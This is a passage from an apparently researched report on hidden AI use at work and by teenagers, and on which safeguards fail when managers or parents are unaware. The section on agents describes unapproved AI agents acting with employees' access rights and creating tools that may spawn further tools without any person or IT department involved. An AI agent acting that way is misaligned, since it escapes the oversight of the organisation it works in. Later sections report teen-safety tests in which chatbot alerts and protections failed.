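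The 61% in Gillespie and colleagues' Melbourne study looks much higher, partly because it includes people who had only rarely avoided revealing their AI use and excludes the 27% of workers who never use AI. Among AI users, 42% had avoided revealing it sometimes or more often. Among all workers, about 45% had done so at least once (61% of 73%), and about 31% had done so more than rarely. The 31% is close to the Australian figures.

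That agreement is encouraging, but the questions differ. Gillespie and colleagues didn't specify whom the worker had avoided telling. An employee may hide AI use from a client or a competitive colleague but be open about it with the boss. An employee who never thought to mention a chatbot hasn't avoided revealing anything, but the manager may be just as unaware of it.

Hidden use also seems to vary with company size. In Fusion's survey, 83% of white-collar employees at businesses with over 5,000 staff said they were open with their employer about using AI, compared with 57% at small businesses. Perhaps large companies are more likely to have an approved tool and a policy, so their staff have permitted use they can disclose. If the pattern is real, BlackFog and Lenovo missed the companies with the most hidden use, because both surveyed only large ones.

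Butler cites a survey by the National Cybersecurity Alliance, an American non-profit, in which 43% of AI users had shared sensitive information with AI tools without their employer's knowledge. Some of these employers may have known about the tool but not about the information being shared.

### Whether workers tell the truth in surveys

All of these estimates depend on people admitting to something they may be hiding from their employer. An anonymous survey makes admitting it easier, but Gillespie and colleagues warn that their results may still understate misuse, because people tend to give answers that make them look good.

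Ling, Kale and Imas (2026) used indirect questions to test for this problem in *Underreporting of AI use*. They asked 338 University of Chicago students about their own AI use and about other students'. According to The Hechinger Report, 60% said that they used AI tools, while 90% thought that the average student did. Some students may have concealed their own use. They may also have overestimated other students' use, which is easy to do when people talk about AI constantly, and the gap alone can't separate the two explanations. Students also have different reasons from employees for hiding AI use. The study is a good reason to treat survey answers about AI use as highly uncertain, but it doesn't justify adding 30 percentage points to the workplace figures.

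The sponsors' interests probably bias the figures in the other direction. BlackFog sells products that stop data leaving a company, and a high figure for unapproved AI use helps to sell them. HRD reports that Okta, which sells software for controlling who can log in to what, commissioned research that put unapproved use at 52%. Cybernews's press release quoted the head of product at nexos.ai, which sells businesses managed access to AI models. *Lurking in the shadows*, in the Journal of Accountancy, reports that this executive advised companies to get "secure, approved tools".

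A sponsor's commercial interest doesn't make its survey wrong, and it can't explain all the variation between surveys. The highest figure in the table comes from a careers website, while one of the lowest comes from Lenovo, which sells computers and services to IT departments. Question wording and choice of sample seem to matter more, but sponsors have some choice over both, and over which number goes in the headline.

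### Senior staff who break the rules themselves

In several surveys, senior staff report more hidden AI use than junior staff. TechRadar's *Many workers are using unapproved AI tools at work* breaks down the Cybernews results by rank, with 93% of executives and senior managers using unapproved tools, compared with 73% of managers and 62% of professionals. TechCentral.ie's *Shadow AI is widespread and executives use it the most* (2025) reports a similar finding from the security company UpGuard, which also found that security leaders were more likely to report using unapproved tools.

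In a survey by BlackFog, 69% of presidents and other top executives believed that speed mattered more than privacy or security, compared with 37% of people in administrative roles.

The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. A survey of 1,003 workers is unlikely to include many executives, so the 93% may rest on a small group. The meaning of "unapproved" is also unclear for a chief executive, who may be the person entitled to approve the tool. The Melbourne study provides firmer evidence. Gillespie and colleagues found that people with higher incomes were more likely to break AI policies, even after allowing for how often they used AI, but the effect was small, with income accounting for about 3% of the variation.

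A manager who uses a forbidden chatbot may be quicker to recognise its style in an analyst's memo. She is also less likely to report the analyst, since doing so would invite questions about her own work. The manager would then know about the analyst's chatbot use, but the company would not. She could still check the memo properly, but the company could not decide whether the chatbot was safe for client data, and it might keep assuring clients that nobody used one.

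Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues heard that some of the people using AI informally at the infrastructure operators were administrators, whose accounts have far more access than those of ordinary staff. An administrator using a chatbot sends out only the company data they choose to paste, but an AI agent could use the administrator's access directly.

### What changes when staff run agents

Unlike a chatbot, which mostly answers questions, an AI agent takes actions. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes an agent as software in which a language model repeatedly decides on actions and carries them out with tools, such as a web browser or the command line. An agent on an employee's laptop works with that employee's access rights, so it can open the same files, install software, and write a program and schedule it to run every night.

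Suppose the analyst installs an agent and asks it to speed up her loan assessments. It writes a script that collects new applications each morning, sends them to a language model, and saves a draft assessment of each. She likes the drafts and doesn't look into how they are produced. Her manager doesn't know about the agent or the script, and the analyst knows only about the agent. If the manager asked which AI tools she used, she could answer honestly without mentioning the script, even though it handles every client's file.

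Canale and Soulis call tools of this kind second-order shadow IT, because an unapproved agent created them. They argue that agents speed up the growth of shadow IT because agents can make tools at almost no cost, agents act without asking the IT department, and some of the tools that agents make can use AI to make more tools without a person involved.

In BlackFog's survey, 51% of employees had connected AI tools to other work systems without the IT department's approval or oversight. Only 49% used unapproved tools, so at least a few employees must have made unapproved connections to approved tools. Canale and Soulis also cite a security vendor's study of nearly 10,000 developers' computers. About half had at least one MCP server, a small program that gives an agent access to, for example, a database or a browser. Some of these servers were missing from the company's central inventory.

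The growth argument itself is a simple model of how many unapproved tools a company has from one month to the next. In slightly simplified notation:

*next month's tools = this month's tools × (1 + c − r) + n*

Here *n* is the number of new tools that employees make with their agents during the month. The letter *c* stands for the new tools that existing tools create by themselves, as a fraction of the total, and *r* is the fraction that disappears because the company finds and removes them or people abandon them.

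With ordinary shadow IT, *c* is zero because only people add tools, so the total levels off once everyone who wants unapproved software has it. With agents, tools can also create new tools. If they do so faster than old ones disappear (*c* > *r*), the total grows exponentially, even if the company hires nobody.

Canale and Soulis illustrate this with made-up values, in which every 100 existing hidden tools create 10 more each month. If only 5 of every 100 disappear each month, the total grows by at least 5% a month and doubles in about 14 months or less. If 15 disappear, the total stops growing, but it settles at ten tools per employee, which is ten times the level without agents. A company can deliberately raise *r* only by removing tools it has found.

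The exponential growth comes from a model that assumes each tool keeps producing others at a steady rate. In reality, people would run out of useful tasks to automate, and someone would notice the computing bill. Canale and Soulis say they know of no data on how quickly agents' tools create further tools without a person involved, and they don't claim any organisation has passed the threshold. They also wrote the paper to introduce their own open-source detection software, so the argument for finding agents supports their project. The argument's first two parts, cheap tools and agents that act with their user's rights, are well documented. The third, tools that multiply by themselves, is plausible but unmeasured.

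Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues found no evidence of informal use of AI agents at the infrastructure operators. The informal AI use they heard about up to April 2026 was mainly people typing into public chatbots. This is only weak evidence against rapid growth in agent use in that industry. Infrastructure operators are more cautious than most companies, and the interviewees were senior staff describing what they could see. They would probably have missed a script that an agent had written on someone's laptop.

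## Why do people hide their AI use from the person responsible for them?

Some people hide their AI use because they expect a bad reaction. Workers may expect to look lazy, and teenagers to lose the app. Others have just never brought it up, without meaning to hide it. Experiments show fairly clearly that admitting to AI use can damage a worker's reputation, though perhaps not where nearly everyone uses AI. The evidence on teenagers is less direct. It comes mostly from two decades of research on what they tell their parents about their friends and free time, and most of that research is correlational.

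### Concealing AI use and never mentioning it

Two workers in *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026), an interview study of AI in the workplace, show the difference between hiding AI use and not mentioning it. One kept quiet about her use around older colleagues who looked down on generative AI, because it was "just best not to agitate them". The other used ChatGPT on a big screen that anyone could see. "I don't hide it," he said, but he didn't go to coffee mornings and start talking about AI. If he worked from home, his colleagues might know as little about his AI use as her colleagues know about hers.

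Respondents in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) were similarly divided. One didn't "tend to tell people" about using AI for emails, while another "would probably be ashamed to admit using the tools". Some would tell colleagues but not clients.

Silence can also feel perfectly proper to the person keeping it. In the interviews behind *The Fabricated Front* (2026), workers could describe AI as a matter of efficiency, with nothing concealed, when it changed how they did a job but left the finished product the same. They were more careful when the work was supposed to carry their own voice. An analyst who thinks this way might no more mention a chatbot than a spell-checker. (An AI interviewer conducted these interviews, and some participants listed for it the things they kept from managers and clients.)

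If the analyst at the lending company has simply never mentioned her chatbot, adding a line to the memo template that asks which tools she used may be enough to get her to disclose it. If she is hiding it, she may lie in response, so her manager first has to make it safer for her to answer honestly.

### What admitting AI use costs a worker

*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) tested whether workers are right to expect others to think less of them for using AI. It reports four online experiments with more than 4,400 people (described in detail in *People who use AI may pay a social price*, Dolan, 2025). In the first, 497 people imagined doing a task at work with either a generative AI tool or an ordinary dashboard. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and coworkers to see them as lazier, more replaceable, less competent and less diligent.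 They also said they would be less likely to tell anyone about the tool.

The second experiment suggested they were right to worry. Its 1,215 participants read short descriptions of employees who had received help from AI, from a coworker or from no one. They rated the AI users as lazier, less competent, less diligent and less independent than the other two groups, whatever the employee's age, gender or occupation.

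In the third experiment, 1,718 people played hiring managers and chose between candidates who used AI daily and candidates who never did. They knew their own pay depended on how well the person they chose performed. Managers who didn't use AI tended to choose candidates who didn't either, while managers who used it frequently tended to choose the daily users. In the last experiment, with 1,006 people, the penalty disappeared when the job was digital and clearly suited to AI, such as sending personalised emails.

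All of these evaluators were strangers who had read a few lines about the person they were evaluating. Reif told Dolan that the effect might be weaker when the evaluator already knows the person, as the lending manager knows her analyst.

*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments, with more than 5,000 participants, in which people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI. According to a Datbot blog post for businesses, *AI transparency with customers*, trust fell by 18% among investors judging an advertiser and by 20% among clients judging a graphic designer, although the work was the same. In the experiments, trust fell even when the disclosure was worded more softly or was compulsory. An employer's rule that staff must declare their AI use therefore leaves them with the same reason to hide it.

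Keeping quiet is risky too. Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use than when the user admitted it. For a worker who cares only about being trusted, concealment is therefore a gamble, and it pays when:

*chance of exposure < trust lost by admitting it ÷ trust lost by being exposed*

If being caught using AI loses someone twice as much trust as admitting it, for example, hiding it is the better choice as long as the chance of being caught is below 50%. An analyst who uses a personal account on her own phone may reasonably think her chance of being caught is well below that.

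### Whether the penalty is fading

The experiments closest to ordinary work have produced conflicting results. *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 1,026 engineers reviewed the same Python code. Reviewers who were told that the code's author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower on average, and the penalty was harsher for women and older workers.

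Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, looked for the same penalty at Microsoft and did not find it. Each of 447 engineers reviewed four pieces of code, randomly labeled as written by a junior or senior author, with or without AI. The effect of the AI label on perceived competence was −0.07 standard deviations, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The experiment had a better than 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the −0.31 found in the earlier study.

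The most likely reason is that the people judging were different. In the earlier study, 41% of engineers had adopted AI, and the penalty came almost entirely from engineers who hadn't (−0.46, compared with −0.02 among adopters). At Microsoft, 97.8% used AI to write code. This explanation also fits the hiring experiment, in which managers who used AI themselves preferred candidates who did.

Another possible explanation is that some Microsoft reviewers missed the AI label. It was in the text accompanying the code, and nobody checked whether each participant had read it. Some clearly had, since reviewers mentioned AI in 28 of 238 written comments on AI-labelled code, compared with 7 of 236 on the rest. Reviewers did rate the same code lower when it was labelled as a junior engineer's work. Most of the researchers also work for Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools.

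The penalty for admitting AI use probably shrinks as such use becomes normal, but it may not disappear everywhere. Schilke and Reimann found that people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate still lost trust in those who admitted using it, but less than others did. According to The Next Web's *Bosses want you to use AI. Then they credit the AI*, Christoph Riedl of Northeastern University combined 13 studies across many jobs and found that managers consistently rated work lower when staff admitted using a chatbot. Workers could largely avoid this by keeping control of the core task and explaining what they had done themselves.

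The Microsoft engineers were also very comfortable with others knowing they used AI to write code, scoring 6.17 out of 7, but they were slightly less keen for others to know. Like the man with the big screen, some of them may well answer honestly if asked but never raise the subject themselves.

### How workers behave when someone is watching

These experiments measure what observers think of AI users. Almog's *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) used a field experiment to measure how workers respond to such judgments. Almog hired 450 freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork to sort images with the help of AI recommendations. An HR specialist would review their results and help decide who got a second job at double the rate. Some workers learned that the specialist would see only their accuracy, while others learned that the specialist would also see how often they had changed an answer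 to match the AI's.

Workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases when their reliance on it was private and 26.2% when it was visible. Visibility also lowered their accuracy from 79.1% to 76.4%. They gave up correct answers and some chance of more work to avoid looking dependent on a tool their employer had supplied. Telling them that the specialist knew about their strong track records made no difference.

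The workers' fear was realistic. Almog brought some of them back to rate one another and offered them money for picking the most accurate partner. They marked a partner down slightly more for three extra AI-assisted answers than for one wrong answer.

Workers can also change how they use their own tools depending on who will see their work. In *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026), participants who expected an AI to assess their writing used outside help twice as often as those who expected a human. The researchers inferred outside help from pasted text, so they would have missed anyone who retyped a chatbot's answer. Part of the difference could therefore be that participants who expected a human hid their outside help better.

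### Unclear rules, missing tools and fear of replacement

*Why Hide AI Use?*, a study of marketing employees who already use AI, linked silence about that use to factors including fear of negative evaluation, anxiety about AI, job insecurity, low trust in management and unclear policy. Fear of negative evaluation and trust in management were among the best predictors of silence. No single condition was necessary, and several different combinations were associated with high levels of silence, so an employer who fixes only one of these problems may see little change.

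These findings are associations. Low trust in management could make people hide their AI use, but hiding it may also lead them to see management as a threat. The same caution applies to *Hidden Generative AI Use in Consulting*, which treats concealment as a form of workplace silence. Consultants sell their own expertise, so admitting to AI help can raise the question of what the client is paying for. The experimental evidence on job security is also limited. In Reif and colleagues' first experiment, people expected to look more replaceable, but the experiment did not show that this particular expectation kept them quiet.

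Many workplaces have no AI policy or have unclear rules, so workers have to guess what is allowed. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* found uncertainty and a lack of transparency even where managers informally tolerated AI use. An analyst who doesn't know whether chatbots are allowed risks being told no if she asks. If her company doesn't provide an AI tool, she would also have to admit to using a personal account. Surveys suggest that many employers don't provide one, but they can't show how much concealment this causes.

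### How parents come to know things

Parents depend on what a teenager chooses to tell them, much as managers depend on employees, although a teenager doesn't have to worry about promotion. The best-known evidence comes from *Parental Monitoring* (Stattin and Kerr, 2000). Researchers at the time generally believed that parents who tracked their children closely kept them out of trouble. Stattin and Kerr noticed that these researchers had usually measured how much parents knew, not how closely they tracked their children, and had assumed that parents knew it because they had been watching.

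Stattin and Kerr separated the possible sources of parents' knowledge about their children in a study of 703 14-year-olds in central Sweden and their parents. A parent can learn something because the child discloses it, because the parent asks (solicitation), or because the parent sets rules that require the child to report where they are going (control). Parents' knowledge came mainly from disclosure, which was also the source most closely linked to less delinquency. These results held for boys and girls, for parents' and children's answers, and whether or not the child had problems. Stattin and Kerr also reported similar results from 1,186 families.

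*Do Parenting Practices and Child Disclosure Predict Parental Knowledge?* (Liu, Chen and Brown, 2019) later combined 32 studies. The table shows how strongly each factor correlated with how much parents knew, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Factor | All studies | Measured at one time | Followed over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child's disclosure | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
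| Parental warmth | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Rules and supervision | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Parents' questions | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.20 |

Disclosure comes out ahead overall, but the other correlations aren't negligible. When researchers followed families over time, the relationships were weaker and the differences between the factors were no longer statistically significant. (The figure for warmth over time rests on a single study.)

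### Do parents' questions and rules produce disclosure?

Critics of Stattin and Kerr's conclusion object that parents influence what their children disclose. If a father asks about his daughter's day and she tells him, both have contributed to what he learns. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall add, in *A Historical Overview of the Field*, that only one question in what Stattin and Kerr described as a measure of voluntary disclosure was about willingness to disclose. A child who answered dutifully when asked could therefore score as one who volunteered the information.

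Liu and colleagues reached a similar view. In their statistical model, parental warmth and control together accounted for almost half of the variation in how much children disclosed. They concluded that disclosure is better understood as the way good parenting leads to parents' knowledge than as the original cause of that knowledge.

It is less certain whether questions in particular draw out disclosure. *Parent-Adolescent Communication and Adolescent Delinquency* compared each family with itself over time and found a reinforcing cycle between parents' questions and adolescents' disclosure. But Kiesner, Dishion and colleagues (2009), in *Temporal Dynamics Linking Aspects of Parent Monitoring with Early Adolescent Antisocial Behavior*, followed 303 Italian and French Canadian adolescents from age 13 to 14 and found no effects from one year to the next. They suggested that parents and children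 may influence each other in the moment, which a yearly questionnaire would miss.

The most recent large study gives the objection modest support. Selçuk, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,215 adolescents in eight countries at ages 13, 15 and 16 for *A Longitudinal Study of Parental Solicitation, Rule-Setting, and Psychological Control as Predictors*. Neither parents' questions nor their rules predicted later disclosure on the full scale. When the researchers dropped the items about keeping secrets and measured only what teenagers volunteered, parents' questions predicted slightly more disclosure (standardised effects of about 0.1).

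So the 14-year-old's father shouldn't just wait for her to speak. Asking probably helps a little, but he has to know enough to ask about chatbots, and many parents don't. *The Swedish longitudinal Gothenland Millennium Cohort for studying wellbeing from early adolescence* summarises Swedish research in which parents often overestimated both how much they knew and how much their children told them.

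### What teenagers think is their own business

How much teenagers tell their parents depends on the subject. In American research that Tilton-Weaver and Marshall review, parents and adolescents often disagreed about which matters parents should regulate, and trying to monitor something a teenager considered personal could provoke resistance. Teenagers were more willing to tell their parents things when they thought their parents had a legitimate say or when they wanted their help. They held back to avoid punishment or unwanted control, and sometimes because they saw no need to report an ordinary evening out with friends. Some would tell their parents only if asked.

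The late-night conversation about lunch doesn't fit neatly into these categories. The girl might accept that her health is her father's concern but think that a quarrel with the girls at her table is not. To tell him about her health, she would have to explain the quarrel.

She is also at an age when secrecy becomes more common. *The development of parental monitoring during adolescence*, which combines 31 longitudinal studies, found that adolescents disclosed slightly less and became slightly more secretive as they grew older. *Social Media Use and Monitoring for Adolescents With Depression* describes keeping secrets as typical at this age, particularly when a teenager expects bad consequences.

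The most obvious risk of a parent finding out about a chatbot is losing access to it. Parents in the Reddit study of AI companions often responded by restricting access or reading the chats, and many of the teenagers' posts described the comfort or company they would lose. The posts show why some teenagers value confiding in AI, but not that they choose a chatbot in order to keep something from their parents. Some may use one simply because it is available late at night.

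Studies reviewed in *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) found that students who felt guiltier about using AI were less willing to report it openly, and that vague classroom rules made the decision more embarrassing.

### Does punishing disclosure leave the responsible person knowing less?

Both literatures suggest that bad reactions to disclosure lead people to hide their AI use, but neither has tested the whole claim. The workplace experiments are good causal evidence that disclosure lowers other people's opinion of the user, at least where AI use is not yet normal. They are weaker evidence that this makes people hide their use. In the first of Reif and colleagues' experiments, people who imagined using AI said they would disclose less, but that is only an intention about an imaginary job. None of the experiments had real managers react well or badly to an admission and then checked whether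 their staff admitted to AI use again.

The closest evidence comes from Almog, where workers who expected a penalty for using AI used it less. Those workers had no way to hide their use, but an analyst with a chatbot on their phone could keep using it secretly instead of giving it up. A manager who punishes AI use might therefore get less of it overall but know about a smaller share of what remains.

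A harsher policy could reduce AI use and still increase hidden use. Suppose that 100 analysts use chatbots, 50 of them tell their managers, and a harsher policy then cuts the number of users by 14%, the size of the drop in Almog's experiment. Of the 86 who remain, if fewer than 36 (about 42%) still tell their managers, more than 50 people are hiding their use, which is more than before the policy.

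Nearly all the evidence on teenagers is correlational. Tilton-Weaver and Marshall, citing studies of Swedish adolescents, report that parents' angry reactions to disclosure "do not seem to help". But a child who misbehaves has more to hide and gives parents more to be angry about, so anger and secrecy could go together without one causing the other.

Selçuk and colleagues partly address this problem by following the same adolescents for three years and adjusting for how much they disclosed at the start. Teenagers who at 13 had parents who used psychological control, such as inducing guilt or withdrawing affection, were more likely to see their parents as overcontrolling at 15, and those who saw them that way disclosed less at 16. The effect along this path was statistically significant but tiny (−0.01 standard deviations), and all the measures came from the teenagers.

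Rules alone did not predict less disclosure in that study. The father could probably ban phones after midnight without his daughter telling him less. He has somewhat more reason to worry about responding coldly when she admits that she broke the rule and stayed up talking to a chatbot.

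## Which safety measures fail when the responsible person is unaware?

A safeguard fails completely if the responsible person has to switch it on but doesn't know there is anything to switch on. Parental controls for chatbots are the clearest example. Checking finished work fails less badly, because a lending manager will read a memo whether or not she knows a chatbot helped write it. Protections built into the AI system, such as refusing dangerous requests, work just as well when nobody else knows about the conversation, but they don't bring anyone in to help.

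| Safeguard | What it needs from the responsible person | What happens if that person is unaware |
|---|---|---|
| Account linking | Sending or accepting an invitation | It never starts |
| Company AI accounts with logs | Buying the accounts and getting staff to use them | The logs miss whatever staff do elsewhere |
| Checking a document | Reading it and testing its claims | The check goes ahead, perhaps with too little suspicion |
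| Refusals and content limits | Nothing | No change |
| Age prediction | Nothing | No change |

### How ChatGPT's account linking works

ChatGPT's parental controls require a link between a parent's account and a teenager's. Either person can send an invitation to the other's phone number or email address, according to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, and nothing changes until the other person accepts. A teenager can link to only one parent or guardian at a time, while a parent can link to several teenagers.

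Once the accounts are linked, the parent can set quiet hours, when the teenager can't open ChatGPT, and can turn off features such as voice mode and image generation. The provider also starts sending the parent safety alerts, which warn that the teenager may be in danger. Linking doesn't let the parent read any conversations.

Either the parent or the teenager can unlink their accounts at any time. If the teenager does, OpenAI notifies the parent, who then loses the settings and the alerts. These terms date from OpenAI's original announcement, *Introducing parental controls*.

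Suppose the 14-year-old in the opening example uses ChatGPT. Quiet hours starting at 11 p.m. would stop her 1 a.m. conversations. OpenAI's alerts also cover signs of disordered eating, although a girl who skips lunch to avoid her classmates might not trigger one. But her father has never heard of the app, so he has no reason to open an account and invite her to link hers. She could invite him, but he would learn from the invitation that she uses a chatbot. They therefore can't link their accounts while her use is hidden from him.

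The notice about unlinking doesn't help a parent whose teenager never linked an account, because OpenAI has no parent to notify. Even a teenager with a linked account could open a second one or use ChatGPT without signing in, and the parent's settings would not apply.

A link can also end by mistake if ChatGPT wrongly classifies a linked teenager as 18 or over. The controls and alerts then stop, and OpenAI notifies both the parent and the teenager. According to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*, the parent can't correct the error because only the teenager can verify their own age, and even after that the family may have to link the accounts again. A teenager who didn't want the controls may put this off, but the parent at least knows about the chatbot and can insist.

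### How many families use parental controls

It is hard to find out how many families have linked their ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI's help page on parental controls explains every setting but doesn't give the number of users.

The best-known figures are older and come from social media. At the end of 2022, fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram used its parental supervision. In 2024, NBC News reported on documents showing that parental controls covered 400,000 of Snapchat's 60 million users under 18, or about 0.7%.

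These figures are old, and the rate for chatbots may be higher or lower. Parents have read a lot about chatbots and teenagers since then, and most say they wouldn't want their teenager to get emotional support from one, so they may be more willing to link accounts. But a parent who thinks of ChatGPT as a homework tool may see less to supervise than on Instagram. Without a current count, 10% is a reasonable guess for an example but shouldn't be treated as an estimate.

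### Why better detection helps so few teenagers

An alert protects a teenager only if four things go right. The parent has to know about the chatbot, the family has to have linked accounts, the system has to detect the danger, and the parent has to respond well. The chance of all four is the product of their individual chances, where each one assumes that the earlier steps have already gone right:

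*parent knows (0.8) × accounts linked (0.1) × danger detected (0.7) × parent responds well (0.8) = 0.045, or about 4.5%*

The first value is the highest consistent with the survey totals from McClain and colleagues. The 0.1 is based on a figure for Instagram, which is a share of all teenagers. The share among those whose parents know would be slightly higher. The other two values are invented.

The arithmetic is easier to follow with 1,000 teenagers who are in danger and talking to a chatbot about it:

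| What happens | Teenagers |
|---|---|
| The parent doesn't know about the chatbot | 200 |
| The parent knows but hasn't linked accounts | 720 |
| The accounts are linked but the system misses the danger | 24 |
| The parent gets an alert but responds badly | 11 |
| The parent gets an alert and responds well | 45 |

If OpenAI built a perfect detector, it would catch the 24 teenagers the system now misses, about 19 of whom would have a parent who responds well. That would raise the total only from 4.5% to 6.4%. Persuading twice as many parents to link accounts would raise it to 9% with the same detector. Because no probability can exceed 1, improving detection from 0.7 can multiply the total by about 1.4 at most, while increasing linking from 0.1 could in principle multiply it by ten.

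Awareness alone has a limited effect for the same reason. If every parent knew about the chatbot but still only one in ten of them linked accounts, the total would reach 5.6%. By far the largest group in the table is the 720 teenagers whose parents know about the chatbot but haven't linked accounts. Some of these parents may not know how their child uses it, believing, for example, that it is for French verbs. Others may have decided against linking, or never heard that it was possible. A campaign that told parents "your child probably uses a chatbot" would reach the parents of the 200 teenagers who don't yet know, but it would do little for the 720 unless it also persuaded their parents to link.

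The result is very sensitive to the guesses, and falls to 0.3% if Snapchat's rate of uptake replaces Instagram's. The value for detection may also be much too high. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, reports that testers received no alerts when they explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) also reports that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its linking process.

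Two in 450 isn't a detection rate, because a single dangerous conversation can contain many prompts. OpenAI's help page warns that alerts can take a few hours to start working after a family links accounts, which might explain some of the missing alerts if the testers began immediately. Still, if the true detection rate were 0.1, only about 0.6% of the teenagers would get useful help from an alert.

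Families that link accounts also differ from those that don't. A teenager with something to hide may refuse the invitation, which would make linking rarest among the teenagers who most need it. A frightened parent may insist on linking, which would have the opposite effect. The calculation also covers only help that comes through an alert. A teenager in trouble has a better chance of getting help than 4.5%, because the father may notice at dinner that his daughter is unusually hungry, or a teacher may see her alone at lunchtime.

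### Company accounts that staff don't use

At work, the equivalent of account linking is a company AI account. The employer buys licences, staff sign in with their work identity, and the company can set rules about client data and log what people ask. If a loan assessment goes wrong, the manager can look up what the chatbot produced.

The analyst, though, uses her personal account, so her use doesn't appear in the company's log. If an auditor later asks whether AI was used in that assessment, the manager may search the log, find no entry, and say no in good faith. If there were no log, the manager would at least have had to admit that she couldn't tell.

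Employers have one advantage over parents because a company can buy accounts when it suspects that somebody is using a chatbot, even if it doesn't know who. The analyst may then switch to the company's version because it is better or because she no longer has to pay for her own. The father can't do the equivalent because his daughter has to accept a link. But the company's safeguard covers only the staff who switch, and an analyst who hides her AI use for fear of looking lazy has good reason to avoid an account her manager can inspect.

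### Checking work without knowing that AI produced it

A finished document gives the responsible person something to check even if nobody has mentioned AI. This protection depends on someone checking the document, as two law firms learned in a California insurance dispute.

Michael Wilner, a retired judge, wrote the sanctions order in *Lacey v. State Farm* (C.D. Cal., 2025) as the special master whom the federal court had appointed to handle the parties' disputes over evidence. According to the order, a lawyer at the firm Ellis George used AI tools to produce an outline for a brief and sent it to lawyers at K&L Gates, who represented the same client. They worked the material into the brief and submitted it, and nobody at either firm appears to have checked the research first. Wilner wrote that the K&L Gates lawyers didn't know the outline came from AI and didn't ask the lawyer who had sent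 it.

About nine of the 27 legal citations in the ten-page brief were wrong in some way, and at least two of the authorities do not exist. Several quotations attributed to real judicial opinions were also false.

The K&L Gates lawyers had a duty to check the work they submitted, even though they were not their colleague's managers. Under the federal rules, a lawyer who submits a document certifies that its legal arguments have a basis in law, as far as the lawyer knows after a reasonable inquiry. That duty applies whether or not the lawyer knows that AI was used. A lawyer who looks up an invented case will find that it doesn't exist, whether a chatbot or a junior lawyer put it in the brief.

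Even a very small check would probably have been enough to find a problem. Suppose that a lawyer picks three of the 27 citations at random and looks them up, and that doing so always exposes a bad one. With nine bad citations, the chance that all three are sound is:

*18/27 × 17/26 × 16/25 = 0.28*

So three look-ups have a 72% chance of finding at least one error, and five have an 89% chance.

Wilner didn't know about the AI either, but he did look up the cases, because the brief had "persuaded (or at least intrigued)" him. He could not confirm two of them and emailed the lawyers. Later that day, K&L Gates sent him a revised brief without the two citations and thanked him for catching errors that had been "inadvertently included". About half a dozen other AI errors remained. Wilner learned about the AI and the remaining fabrications only after he ordered the lawyers to explain themselves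 in more detail.

Ignorance of the AI therefore matters most after the first error turns up. A lawyer who thinks that a colleague slipped up twice will correct two citations. One who knows that a chatbot wrote the outline has reason to distrust all 27, because whatever produced the first false case could easily have produced others. (It isn't clear from the order whether the K&L Gates lawyers had learned about the AI by the time they sent the revised brief. If they had, their failure was one of candour as well as checking.)

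Wilner blamed both firms. He found that sending the outline without disclosing its origin had put the other lawyers "in harm's way", but he also called their own conduct "deeply troubling" because they had failed to check the research or to fix it when he warned them. He threw out the briefs, ordered the firms to pay $31,100, and denied the client the evidence her lawyers had requested, although he acknowledged that she was not at fault. He did not penalise any individual lawyer.

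The lending manager has a harder job than these lawyers did. Anyone with access to a legal database can check whether a case exists. If the analyst's memo describes the client's income as stable, there may be no source to look up, and the manager would have to judge that herself from the bank statements. She could do this for a few memos but probably not for all of them, and if she doesn't know about the chatbot, she can't tell which ones most need checking.

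She also can't learn from reading the memo that the client's file has gone to an outside company. The breach of confidence would be just as serious even if the memo were correct in every detail.

### What refusals and content limits can do

When a user types a dangerous request, the AI system assesses it and declines, gives a more careful answer, or suggests where to find help. This involves only the user and the system, so it works the same way whether or not the responsible person, such as a parent, knows the system is being used.

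Protections built into a chatbot can still fail. The Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a version with extra protections for minors, in August 2026. The new version still refused explicit sexual roleplay, but other protections failed, and some performed worse than before the launch. The institute rated the product an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18 and worried that it could give parents false confidence. That danger applies mainly to parents who know about the chatbot and relax because of the word "Teens". When a parent doesn't know about the chatbot, the child depends entirely on these protections.

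Refusals also address only part of the problem. If the 14-year-old asked how to lose weight dangerously fast, a good system would decline and encourage her to eat. But most of what she writes is about the girls at her table, which gives the system no reason to refuse. A kind and sensible reply may be the best the system can give her, but it leaves her father no better informed.

Chatbot refusals hardly help at work. A request to assess whether a client can repay a loan is ordinary, so there is no obvious reason for a chatbot to refuse it. The chatbot usually can't detect whether the person asking has the employer's permission to use it.

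### How age prediction protects without a parent

Many content limits apply only to minors, so the provider has to identify them. Teenagers who give their real age when they sign up to ChatGPT get the extra protections automatically. OpenAI announced in *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) that, for those who don't, it would estimate from account activity whether the user is likely to be under 18.

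ChatGPT predicts a user's age from signals that include the general topics they discuss, the times of day they are active, and how long the account has existed, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. If the system concludes that the user may be under 18, it moves the account to ChatGPT for Teens, even if the user entered an adult's date of birth. The teenage version limits graphic violence, viral challenges, romantic roleplay, and content that promotes extreme beauty standards or unhealthy dieting. The user can continue in this version without proving their age.

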